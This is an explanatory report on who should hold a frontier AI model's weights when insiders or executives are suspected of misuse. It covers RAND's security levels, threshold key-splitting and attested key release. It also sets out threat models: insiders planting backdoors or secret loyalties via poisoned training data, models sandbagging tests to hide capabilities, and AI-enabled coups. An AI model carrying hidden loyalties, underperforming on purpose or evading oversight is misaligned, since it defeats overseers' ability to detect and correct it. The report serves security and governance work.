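# Who holds a frontier AI model's weights when insiders are suspected of misuse

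## Model weights, insiders and the parties who could hold control

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored as a file. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run or alter the model. Custody of a model means holding the file or the keys needed to read it. Developers normally keep custody themselves, which suits a threat from outside. When the suspect is an employee or the head of the company, somebody has to decide who keeps the weights and who loses access while the facts are still in dispute. Security researchers have written a good deal about the theft of weights but very little about giving custody to outside custodians or court officers, so the evidence on outside holders comes mostly from other digital assets and from disputes over whole companies.

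In a hypothetical case, a security engineer at an AI developer is reading the access logs of an unreleased model. For three weeks, a senior executive's account has been sending requests to a version without safety filters. The requests concern a firm in which the engineer knows the executive has invested, and no project on file explains them. There may be an innocent reason, such as a confidential deal or a test that someone forgot to register. The engineer has to decide whom to tell and what to switch off. The head of security would be the obvious person to tell, but reports to the executive. Disabling the account would affect only the executive, who would notice within the hour. Shutting down the machines that run the model would also stop the work of several hundred researchers. Neither step would secure a copy of the weights that may already be outside the company.

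*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use their strongest models in-house for weeks or months before any public release, a practice known as internal deployment. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Some staff work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safety filters of the public product. One of the main worries in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* is what people with privileged access to such models might do.

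### What the file contains and where copies sit

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, is the standard work on protecting weights and explains why they matter more than anything else a developer owns. Producing them takes computing power, data and a long run of algorithmic improvements. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning its structure before training begins. RAND put the cost of that computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent for about 750 words, and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

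Controlling who holds the weights does not protect the techniques and design know-how that developers also depend on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can isolate this knowledge as a single digital object. It sits in code, documents and people's heads, and some of it could be passed on in a short conversation. A suspected research director who is locked out of the weights could therefore still help a rival build its next model.

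A model's weights exist in more than one copy. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect a model, all of which require access to the weights: training, research on trained models, internal deployment, the public service, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines. Developers also save snapshots throughout training (Banerjee and Aarne, *AI Integrity*, 2026), and backups add more copies. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report who can access the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. When a developer rents its data centre from a cloud provider, the provider has physical possession of the machines. In *Security* (2025), a talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to scale this back.

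The first job for anyone who takes custody in a dispute is therefore to list every copy of the weights. RAND warns that an otherwise comprehensive defence fails if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. The same applies to a lockout, the temporary withdrawal of a person's or group's access to the weights. It achieves very little if the executive in the example can still reach a backup.

### Using a model without holding it

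Most users of a model have no access to its weights. They send requests through an application programming interface (API), a program on the developer's servers that passes requests to the model and returns its answers. The developer can log the requests, filter them, or close the user's account. Someone who holds the weights file is not subject to these controls, and can also remove the model's safety behaviour through further training. Fine-tuning access is an intermediate level that lets a user adjust a model through the developer's systems without receiving the file. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies separately count the people with each kind of access.

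An incident in April 2026 shows how misuse of access differs from theft of weights. A small group that talked on a private Discord channel gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, by guessing its web address on the day it was announced, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group was still using the model when Bloomberg broke the story (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. Neither account describes any weights leaving Anthropic. The company could therefore end the misuse by cutting off access, which would not have stopped someone with a copy of the weights. But it could do so only after noticing the group, which had kept its access well past launch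 day.

An interface also reveals some information about the model behind it. RAND lists model extraction and distillation among the ways to steal a model. In these attacks, an attacker sends the model a large number of queries and uses the answers to reconstruct it or train an imitation. The main point of agreement among the experts RAND interviewed was that nobody yet knew how well such attacks work.

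### Copying, misuse and tampering

Delaney and colleagues divide what a rogue insider might do into copying the weights out (exfiltration), misusing the model where it is, and maliciously modifying it. Custody of the weights file helps much more against some of these than others.

Control of the weights helps most against copying, because a party that controls every copy, or the keys to every copy, can refuse to release one. This protection works only before a copy is taken, since exfiltration is the one form of misconduct that takes the model out of the developer's control altogether. In 2024, RAND reported that one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly, citing leaks that involved Meta and the French developer Mistral.

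The engineer's log suggests misuse in place, where the weights never move, and custody is poorly suited to stopping that. The machines that serve the model already have the weights loaded and respond to anyone the access rules admit, so the executive could keep using the model even if a custodian guarded the stored file perfectly. Shutting down the service or withdrawing its keys would stop the misuse, but it would also cut off every other user. Access control, meaning the rules and mechanisms that decide who may read, run, alter or move the weights, is more precise, so in a case like this one the person who can edit the access list matters more than the person who holds the file.

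Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, or in future a "secret loyalty", a standing disposition to advance one person's interests. Tampering also differs by where it happens. An insider who crudely edits the stored weights leaves clear traces, because the model performs worse than its saved snapshots. If an insider swaps the whole file for a doctored one, a custodian could catch the swap by checking checksums, short fingerprints that change if any part of the file changes.

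Poisoned training data is much harder to catch. The insider slips harmful examples into the training data, and the finished weights show no obvious mark. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights. An outsider can attempt this by planting text on public websites that developers collect data from. Data used in the later stages of training is largely private, so an attacker usually needs inside access. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that attacks at that point may succeed more often, because an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. In another experiment they cite, an AI judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked still failed to pick out the poisoned samples. A custodian of the file cannot help with this, because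 a matching checksum proves only that the file is the one that came out of training, not that the training was uncorrupted.

### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), broadly defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes former employees and people who have done nothing wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an insider more narrowly, as someone or something inside the security perimeter that has authority to use a system and uses it in a way that those who granted the authority did not approve. This definition is hard to apply to a company's top leaders, because the suspect may be the person who grants the authority.

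In a dispute over weights, it is more useful to define an insider broadly, as anyone with authorised access, whether a member of staff, a contractor, an executive or a director. The term then applies before misuse has been proved, when someone has to decide whether to lock the person out. Intent can also be established later. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) reduce the official US definitions to authorised access plus damaging action, deliberate or not, and argue that AI models themselves now meet both conditions. The hardest custody questions, though, involve people with the power to dismiss the head of security, which an AI model does not have.

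Banerjee and Aarne give three reasons for treating executives separately. Senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls, they can pass off unusual access as a business need, and they may influence the internal review that would examine them. Junior researchers and engineers pose a different risk because they work directly on the training pipeline, the data and the weights, and attract less attention. Banerjee and Aarne's examples of executive wrongdoing (Theranos, Volkswagen, Enron) are corporate frauds in which nobody took or altered a model. They support the general point about unchecked power, but they can't be used to estimate how often executives at an AI developer would abuse it.

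If the account had belonged to another engineer, the head of security could have suspended it that afternoon, kept the logs and started an inquiry. When the suspect is the chief executive, everyone who would take those steps reports to the suspect. A chief executive can ask for the logs, call off the inquiry, or tell a subordinate to copy the weights "for the board". The executive would probably need the subordinate's help, since few chief executives know how to use a training cluster, so there would be at least one witness.

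### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of how well a company protects its weights nearly always use a scale that RAND drew up after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level specifies the strongest attacker a system should be able to withstand and measures for doing so, and includes everything in the levels below it.

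| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Some of the measures on access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Access controls, an access log, best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only; keys in a management system; monitoring of copies across the network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | A software interface that resists copying; approval by several people for sensitive actions; an insider threat programme |
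| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors and others with influence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; no alternative way to recover a key |

The scale first covers insiders at SL3, and RAND describes them as one of the biggest risks remaining for a company at SL2. Its main advice is to give fewer people access to the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) repeats that priority. Some of RAND's experts held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's response to this disagreement is the copy-resistant interface, since most work with a model does not require reading the full weights.

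At SL3, RAND considers insiders who are disgruntled employees. At SL4, it adds people with influence over the company and calls for a security team with the power to refuse requests to compromise on security. RAND leaves all the measures to the developer, which assumes that the developer's leaders want them to work. One SL5 measure forbids any alternative way to recover a lost key, which seems to rule out having an outside custodian hold a reserve key.

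RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well behind. A later assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, places them at roughly SL3. Anthropic conceded in its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, that defending against sophisticated insiders requires more security than it has achieved. The SL3 assessment and Anthropic's admission are compatible if SL3 stops an aggrieved employee acting alone but not one backed by a foreign intelligence service. Neither offers much evidence about misuse by a chief executive.

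### The possible holders

The company's security team is the natural first choice to hold the weights because it knows the systems and can act within minutes, but the chief executive can usually dismiss its members. The board of directors has authority over the chief executive, but it doesn't operate the systems, and the suspect may well be a director.

An outside custodian, independent of both the suspects and their accusers, would hold the weights or the keys while others settle the dispute. The custodian need not hold everything, since engineers can split a key so that no single party can use it alone. A receiver is a person a court appoints to take control of property or a whole company, and answers to the court rather than to management. Someone first has to persuade a judge to appoint the receiver, who will then depend on the company's own engineers to find the copies of the weights.

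A government can order a company to cut off access and back the order with force, but it may also want the model for itself. RAND cautions that weights will be much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services regularly run domestic operations.

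## Why analysts treat leaders and staff as different threats

A chief executive who wants to misuse a model still needs subordinates to carry out the orders, and any of them might refuse or tell someone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence. Forethought is a research group that studies how societies might cope with very capable AI. Its report is about seizing a whole country, a much larger matter than an executive's odd requests about one firm, but the early steps happen inside an AI company, and a custodian would have to deal with those.

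Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. A coup can take only a few people. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to their institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. Forethought thinks this protection would weaken once AI surpassed the best human experts in fields such as hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. It names three risk factors: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

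### How a company head could use each risk factor

An openly loyal AI workforce could come about without any plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a developer builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but management rejects these, arguing that they would harm productivity. The system will then carry out orders that a human engineer might have refused. These could include an order to tamper with the next model, since such tampering may be legal.

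Hidden loyalties would take longer. The chief executive would first replace staff with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and some of them would eventually work for the government or the armed forces. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. But in April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to build a hidden loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because the training took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was easy to find.

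The chief executive can get exclusive access to a model just by asking for it. Forethought expects the request to be for unmonitored use of the strongest model, justified as a way to save time or reduce legal liability. The chief executive can also direct more computing power to favoured projects. Exclusive access and secret loyalty reinforce each other. Someone with sole use of the best research model is well placed to give a model a loyalty that others cannot detect, and that model could then underperform on tests so that outsiders underestimate the capabilities available to the person it serves.

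A senior employee could attempt some of this too, but Forethought considers executives the greater danger because they might hold or demand permissions that nobody else has. A chief executive can reorganise every stage of training, while an engineer who works on one stage can corrupt that stage.

### What insiders can do with a model that stays in the building

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes who could use a model before its release. Access could go to the whole company, selected teams, or a handful of leaders. In the narrowest arrangement the primer covers, only the chief executive has access, and even the board does not.

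Stix and colleagues describe an executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted use of the company's next model. The group may start with legitimate work and drift into pursuing its own aims. It could use the model to write persuasive material, find people's psychological weak points and plan complicated schemes. Stix and colleagues think this would be much harder to detect than other corporate abuse, which normally requires intermediaries and leaves a paper trail.

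An insider can also redirect a model without training it. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before each request, and an employee who can edit it could tell the model to favour that employee's interests. Stix and colleagues cite reports that xAI's Grok 3 at one point had instructions to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed. This is weak evidence about coups, but it is a real example of someone slanting a model without changing its weights. Outsiders could probe Grok's answers because it was a public product, which they cannot do with an internal model.

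Stix and colleagues mostly leave rogue employees aside. Delaney and colleagues concentrate on them, defining insider threats as coming from employees or contractors without singling out executives. Apart from theft, they worry about insiders who use a model to develop biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks, and about sabotage of the company's own research. A saboteur could poison the data one model produces to train the next, or corrupt the tests that decide whether a model is safe. The damage could build up over several generations of models.

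Analysts ask whether an insider has the means, the motive and the opportunity. Evidence on means comes from experiments that measure how much more people can do with an internal model than with public ones. For motive, a company would report its background checks and record of security violations. For opportunity, it would report its access rules, logging and any approvals required for sensitive operations.

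This works reasonably well for staff but much less well for a chief executive. Background checks before hiring help little with a founder, and the people who record security violations may report to the suspect. A chief executive's opportunity for misuse also includes the power to grant exceptions to the access rules. Only the evidence on means is equally useful in both cases, because it concerns what the model can do rather than who is using it.

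### What outsiders would need to know

Until now, outsiders could guess at a developer's progress from its chip purchases and new data centres. Stix and colleagues point out that these signs would be missing if a company used AI to improve its own software. In their simple model, better algorithms currently make AI three times as efficient each year. If an internal AI system raised that yearly factor to nine, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months, because 9^½ = 3.

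The calculation is hypothetical, but it shows how quickly outsiders' knowledge could go out of date. Delaney and colleagues recommend reports to regulators at least every three months, and within 14 days when a change undermines the previous case for safety. Between quarterly reports, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 1.3 at the normal rate and about 1.7 at the faster rate.

The two papers largely agree that outsiders don't know how capable the internal models are, who may use them and for what, and who supervises that use. Stix and colleagues borrow an idea from chemical regulation, where a US manufacturer that wants to test-market a new substance has to tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum number of people who will receive it or be exposed to it. Delaney and colleagues also want to know whether the company logs every interaction with its models and searches the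 logs for unusual patterns. They would put the details on insiders in a confidential annex, since publishing the defences would help someone evade them.

Counts of authorised users would not have exposed the executive in the earlier example, because a report that forty people may use an unfiltered model is accurate whether or not one of them is abusing it. To notice the problem, an outsider would need to know that the requests matched no registered project and who had approved the access. Forethought asks developers to disclose who is using AI, for what purpose and with how much computing power, which comes closer to providing that information.

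Checking for hidden loyalties takes even deeper access. Forethought cites an experiment in which auditors looked for an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. A team that could only question the model failed to find it, while teams with access to the training data succeeded. A regulator or custodian who receives only the finished model might therefore certify it wrongly. Both papers also rely heavily on information from the developer, whose chief executive could be the person under suspicion. As a partial remedy, Forethought proposes protecting whistleblowers and having AI systems alert independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup.

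### How much of the argument depends on future capabilities

Nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup. Forethought's scenarios are hypothetical, and its historical cases involve human soldiers. It acknowledges that all three risk factors require AI far more advanced than the systems of April 2025. Openly loyal and secretly loyal systems would also have to be deployed in governments or armed forces before they could help anyone seize a country.

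| Step | What it needs beyond a chief executive's authority |
|---|---|
| Obtain unfiltered and unlogged use of the best internal model | Nothing, if staff comply |
| Have staff plant a hidden loyalty | Skilled people who agree to do it and keep quiet |
| Have AI plant the loyalty and pass it on | AI that can develop new models with little human involvement |
| Take over weapons through hidden loyalties or hacking | Armed forces that have already deployed fully autonomous systems widely |
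| Build a private force in secret | AI and robots that can design and make weapons without people |

The third step has become more plausible since Forethought described it. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. It has also become better at hacking, and Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws by itself. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, which makes it harder for one company to gain the overwhelming lead that the worst scenarios assume. This competition does not stop one person inside a company from gaining sole use of its best model.

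The case for controlling chief executives differently from staff rests on the first two steps, which require no new technology, so a sceptic can accept it while doubting that anyone will build a secret drone army. The later steps affect how much a company should be willing to sacrifice for those controls. Forethought concedes that many of its safeguards would slow down work, and that detailed logs create legal risk because a court could demand them as evidence. Access to those logs would help in a dispute over custody of the weights, because a judge deciding whether to lock someone out needs a record of what that person did.

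### Safeguards that another faction could capture

Forethought proposes written rules, technical measures to enforce them, and a wider spread of power. Under the rules, the company would train models to refuse anyone, however senior, who asks for help planting a loyalty in a model or evading security. Separate teams would control different stages of training, and several people would review the code. The company would keep checksums of the finished weights in multiple safe places. Staff could use unfiltered models only through a monitored interface or with approval from several people, and a developer might choose not to train such models.

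Forethought admits that a determined chief executive could dismantle much of this, but argues that some measures, such as contract terms agreed with a government customer, involve other parties who could resist. It also expects many would-be offenders to be opportunists. A leader might never think of seizing power until an unrestricted model suggested it, so limiting access to such models could keep the leader from forming the idea as well as from acting on it.

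A more awkward objection is that any body that can stop a chief executive gains power of its own. Forethought itself warns in an appendix that a committee to which AI systems defer could stage a coup. Centralisation has the same problem on a larger scale. A single government project could make frontier weights harder for foreign spies to steal, but in one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the head of such a project replaces its researchers with AI, plants hidden loyalties in military systems and takes over the country. In a company, a rival executive could accuse the chief executive of misuse, get them locked out and end up as the only person with full access.

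Forethought recommends spreading access among several independent holders. It considers access by one actor the worst arrangement, but denying access to everyone is also fragile, because the first person to get around the barrier becomes the only user. How widely to share access depends on what the model can do. Strategic advice should be widely available, while several government bodies should oversee military work. Employees and auditors should share the systems that do AI research, so that nobody can plant a loyalty the others can't detect. Hacking tools should go first to the people who defend critical systems. Inside an AI company, that group should exclude executives and anyone else well placed to plant loyalties.

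Forethought's call for sharing is compatible with RAND's advice to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights. RAND is concerned about how many people could take the file. Forethought mostly wants to share the ability to use a model, inspect it or approve what others do with it, and a controlled interface allows all of that without handing out copies. A developer could therefore keep very few copies of the weights and still require several parties to agree before anyone uses them in a dangerous way.

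Spreading control also has drawbacks. Each additional holder is another person to bribe or hack, and a group may be too slow in an emergency. It also fails if the holders are only formally independent. Stix and colleagues propose an outside board to approve internal use, but note that such a board is no guarantee against misuse if someone else can disband or overrule it, and they cite what happened to OpenAI's previous board.

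### Two readings of the Claude Mythos release

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners under Project Glasswing. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic had no plans to release the model generally, because wide access to the model's hacking abilities would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers.

On the favourable reading, this was responsible because it gave defenders time to repair their systems before attackers obtained similar tools. Forethought had recommended something close to this a year earlier for AI with strong hacking abilities. Early repairs also make a coup harder if such tools let a small group disrupt a country's infrastructure at a critical moment.

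On a critical reading, a private company decided which organisations deserved protection and which could be trusted with a dangerous capability, using its own criteria, which no public body had agreed. Even if Anthropic chose well, the arrangement depended on it continuing to do so, and on nobody taking control of the company to get at the model.

Both readings are reasonable because they concern different dangers. A restricted release protects against misuse by outsiders but does little about insiders who already have access. It may even increase insiders' advantage by prolonging the period when only staff and a few partners can use the model. Stix and colleagues expected developers to hold back their strongest models for commercial reasons. The Mythos release shows that developers can also do so for safety reasons, with the same effect on who has access.

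### What a holder of the weights must be independent of

If these analyses are right, neither the suspect nor the accusers, who may gain from the lockout, must be able to dismiss, pay or instruct the custodian. The custodian must also be independent of the company's AI systems. Forethought warns that a single dominant project could not reliably audit itself, partly because the systems doing the audit might carry the hidden loyalty. A custodian who used the suspect's models to search the logs would run the same risk. Somebody also has to be able to check the custodian, because a custodian who alone held the weights, the keys and the access list would become the single actor that Forethought fears.

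Existing security plans are a poor guide here because they mainly address theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security firm Irregular's summary of a RAND study that its chief executive co-wrote, counts 38 distinct forms of attack. The study estimates how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. According to a RAND newsletter, the methods range from simple social engineering to a military takeover. The study's security levels include disgruntled staff and people with influence over the company, but as possible thieves.

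Security teams guard against theft by watching for unusual copying, large transfers out of the network and attempts to obtain keys. An insider who misuses the model without taking the weights may do none of these things. The signs of that misuse are in the requests people send, the system prompts they edit, the training code they change and the computing power they assign to their own projects. A custodian would need records of all this from the first day, in a copy that the suspect could not alter or delete.

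## Technical ways to divide control over weights

A company can give an outsider the power to block access to a model without handing over a copy. Its engineers encrypt the weights and keep the key separate from the encrypted file. The company stores the file, and an outside custodian holds one share of the key. Neither an executive who steals the file nor a dishonest custodian who has only a key share can then read the weights.

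Custodians of other digital assets have split keys like this for years. The designs published for weights mostly protect a developer from thieves, the company that hosts its machines, or its customers. They need some changes to protect a model from the developer's own chief executive.

### From storage to revocation

In outline, the process runs as follows.

1. The training machines encrypt every copy of the weights they save. Public-key encryption locks with one key and unlocks with another, so the machines can save snapshots that they cannot read back.
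2. Someone who wants to use the model files a request naming the version, the purpose, the software that will run it, the machines and an end date.
3. The holders of the key shares compare the request with the company's register of projects. If enough of them agree, they sign an approval.
4. A key broker, the program that gives out keys, checks the signatures. It also demands proof that the machines are running the approved software, which only attested hardware can supply.
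5. The machines decrypt the weights inside protected memory and start answering requests. No member of staff handles the key or a readable file.
6. The broker logs each request, approval, refusal and release. The software running the model logs who uses it and for what. Both send a copy to storage that the company's executives cannot alter.
7. To revoke access, the broker stops issuing keys, and machines that already hold one must erase it when their permission runs out. If anyone may have seen the key, engineers encrypt the file again under a new one.

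The holders can't approve every loading by hand, since a busy service restarts machines at all hours after faults and updates. They can instead approve a policy, for example that these weights may run under this software on these machines for the next thirty days. The broker applies the policy automatically, and the holders are needed again only to renew or change it.

The scheme suits training less well than serving. A training run that crashes must reload its latest snapshot, and waiting for signatures would leave thousands of processors idle. A standing policy could allow reloads on the same machines without new signatures. But those machines hold the weights in readable form for weeks, so until training ends, the signers mainly control where the snapshots can go next.

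Revoking access by withholding the key does not stop a model that is already loaded. In a dispute, a custodian therefore needs both a share of the key and an agreed way to shut down running services.

### Splitting a key with a polynomial

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known threshold scheme in 1979. It splits a key into n shares so that any k of them restore the key, but k − 1 reveal nothing about it. The idea comes from geometry. Many straight lines pass through one point, but only one passes through two. Similarly, three points determine a parabola, and k points determine a curve whose highest power of x is k − 1.

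To split a secret number s, a computer picks random coefficients and builds the polynomial

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here p is a prime number larger than both s and n, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The first holder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives.

In this example, the secret is 12, the prime is 29, and any three of five holders can restore the secret. If the computer picks 7 and 2 as coefficients, the polynomial is f(x) = 12 + 7x + 2x² (mod 29).

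| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before taking the remainder | 21 | 34 | 51 | 72 | 97 |
| Share | 21 | 5 | 22 | 14 | 10 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret by computing 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), which equals f(0) for any polynomial of this form. That gives 63 − 15 + 22 = 70, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 29, so the secret is 12. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. Holders 1 and 2 alone can work out only that the secret is 19 more than the third holder's share (mod 29). That share could be any whole number from 0 to 28, so the secret could be too, and no amount of computing power would narrow it down.

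A real key has 256 binary digits and needs a much larger prime, but each share is only about as long as the key, regardless of the model's size. If a holder leaves, the computer can draw a new polynomial with the same secret and issue new shares, which do not combine with the old ones. The remaining holders then destroy their old shares.

The basic scheme is vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because the whole key then exists in one place and whoever controls that place controls the key. Engineers can combine the shares only inside attested hardware, or use a variant in which each holder performs part of the decryption and nobody ever assembles the key.

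Which key a developer splits also matters. Blockchain Commons, an organisation that designs key management for digital assets, compares dividing the working key among several servers with dividing only the means of recovering it. Dividing only the means of recovery protects against losing the key but not against someone compromising it. A developer that split its backup key but left the working key on a server under the chief executive's control would likewise have no protection if someone compromised the working key.

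Splitting the only key also complies with RAND's SL5 ban on alternative ways to recover a key, because it doesn't add another way to access the weights. But if too many holders permanently lose their shares, the company loses the model.

### Choosing between two of five and three of five

Blockchain Commons sorts the dangers of key custody into loss, compromise and denial. Owners who keep their own keys mostly risk losing them, while those who use a single outside custodian mostly risk a break-in at the custodian, who can also block their transactions. Dividing the key reduces all three dangers, by amounts that depend on the threshold, which is the number of parts needed to use the key.

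If each of five holders independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 8.1% (1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴). The chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.86% (10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵). Requiring three signatures instead of two therefore makes a corrupt release more than nine times less likely.

If each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable, a 2-of-5 scheme has about a 0.05% chance of failing, because four or more holders must be missing. A 3-of-5 scheme fails if three or more are missing, which has about a 0.86% chance of happening. Requiring the third signature makes a failed release nearly nineteen times more likely, but failure usually means a delay, whereas a corrupt release could put a copy of the weights permanently beyond recovery. On these numbers, 3-of-5 is the better rule for unlocking a model.

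The 10% figure is an illustration, and the assumption that holders fail independently matters more. Suppose some holders report to a corrupt executive and do whatever the executive asks, while each of the others still has a 10% chance of being corrupt or unreachable.

| Holders who obey the executive | Executive can force a release, 2-of-5 | Executive can force a release, 3-of-5 | Executive can block a release, 2-of-5 | Executive can block a release, 3-of-5 |
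|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 0.86% | 0.05% | 0.86% |
| 1 | 34% | 5.2% | 0.37% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 100% | 27% | 2.8% | 27% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 19% | 100% |

(The "force" columns count corrupt outsiders as helping the executive. The "block" columns assume that the executive's subordinates withhold their shares while some of the others cannot be reached.)

If three of the holders in a 3-of-5 scheme obey the same executive, that executive alone can release the weights. Even before anyone suspects the executive, a 10% chance that the executive is corrupt raises the overall risk of a corrupt release from 0.86% to about 10.8%. A company that says five holders protect its weights tells outsiders almost nothing unless it also says who employs them.

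The executive and everyone who reports to the executive should hold at most one share between them. The same reasoning applies to two directors appointed by one investor, and to holders who keep their shares in the same password manager. A custodian firm with two shares counts as one holder.

### Easy to lock, hard to unlock

A threshold scheme by itself makes a model hard to lock. In a 3-of-5 scheme, one worried holder cannot stop access by refusing to sign, because the other four can still supply three shares. Access stops only if three holders refuse. The broker therefore needs a separate stop instruction that overrides approvals it has already received.

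Locking should take fewer people than unlocking because a mistaken lock wastes some days of work, while a mistaken unlock may let someone take a copy that nobody can recall. Locking is also more urgent. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models. It repeats NIST's caution that organisations should weigh the risk of such a rule where safety calls for an immediate response.

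If any one of five holders could lock the model, an instruction to lock it would fail only if all five were unreachable, which has a 0.001% chance on the earlier assumptions. But there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five is corrupt and could misuse the power to lock. If locking requires two holders, the chance of failure rises to 0.05% and the chance that enough holders are corrupt to misuse the lock falls to 8.1%. Requiring two holders to lock the model and three to unlock it is therefore a reasonable starting point. A company could also let one holder lock the model for a few hours while looking for a second.

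Abuse of a lock that is easy to impose would probably look like caution. A rival might freeze the chief executive's access the day before a board vote, citing a missing form. A research manager might stop another team's experiment the week the company allocates computing power. Two holders could keep renewing a short lock indefinitely, or threaten a lock to win an unrelated argument. Any one of these might have an innocent explanation, but repeated locks by the same pair, always close to a deadline, would be much harder to explain.

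Some rules would make locks less rewarding to abuse. Holders who impose a lock would give a written reason and limit the lock to as little as possible, such as one account or one version of the model. They would lose their own access while it lasts, so that nobody could use a lock to become the model's only user. The lock would lapse after, say, three days unless other holders confirmed it. A guilty executive may then only need to wait, so the people who confirm locks must be easy to reach.

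A suspect who holds a share should not vote on unlocking the weights. If three of the remaining four holders must then agree, the chance that too few are reachable rises from 0.86% to 5.2%. Giving the suspect's vote to a reserve holder would lower that chance again.

### Releasing keys only to attested hardware

Companies have long encrypted data on disks and while it crosses a network. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that this protection disappears when a model processes the data, which then sits readable in memory. The model's weights are exposed in the same way. Confidential computing closes this gap with a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine that hardware shields from the software outside it. The hardware can also produce a signed statement of which software is running inside.

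In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for using these statements to decide who gets a model's key. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's chief platform officer Imran Siddique, explains how it works. A manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved software by its measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if the software changes. Both the model's builder and a custodian sign the manifest.

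When a machine requests the model's key, the broker sends it a single-use challenge. The hardware signs a reply that ties together the challenge, the software's measurement and a temporary public key. The broker checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, and confirms that the certificates have not been revoked and that the reply is fresh. It releases the key only if every check passes, and encrypts it so that only that launch of the software can read it.

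This could be very useful against misuse of a model where it already runs, which controlling who holds the file does little to prevent. For example, the holders might approve serving software that checks each user against an access list and logs every request. If a subordinate switches off the logging on orders from the executive in the earlier example, the software's measurement changes, and the broker withholds the key the next time the model loads. Siddique tried a simple version in which the broker released a placeholder key to software with the approved measurement and refused it to software with a different one.

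The manifest also requires software that holds a key to renew its permission at set intervals, and to stop serving the model and erase the key if it fails to renew. This partly fixes the problem of models that are already loaded, provided the software follows the specification. Siddique cautions that a change of state in a test program does not prove that a production machine has wiped its memory.

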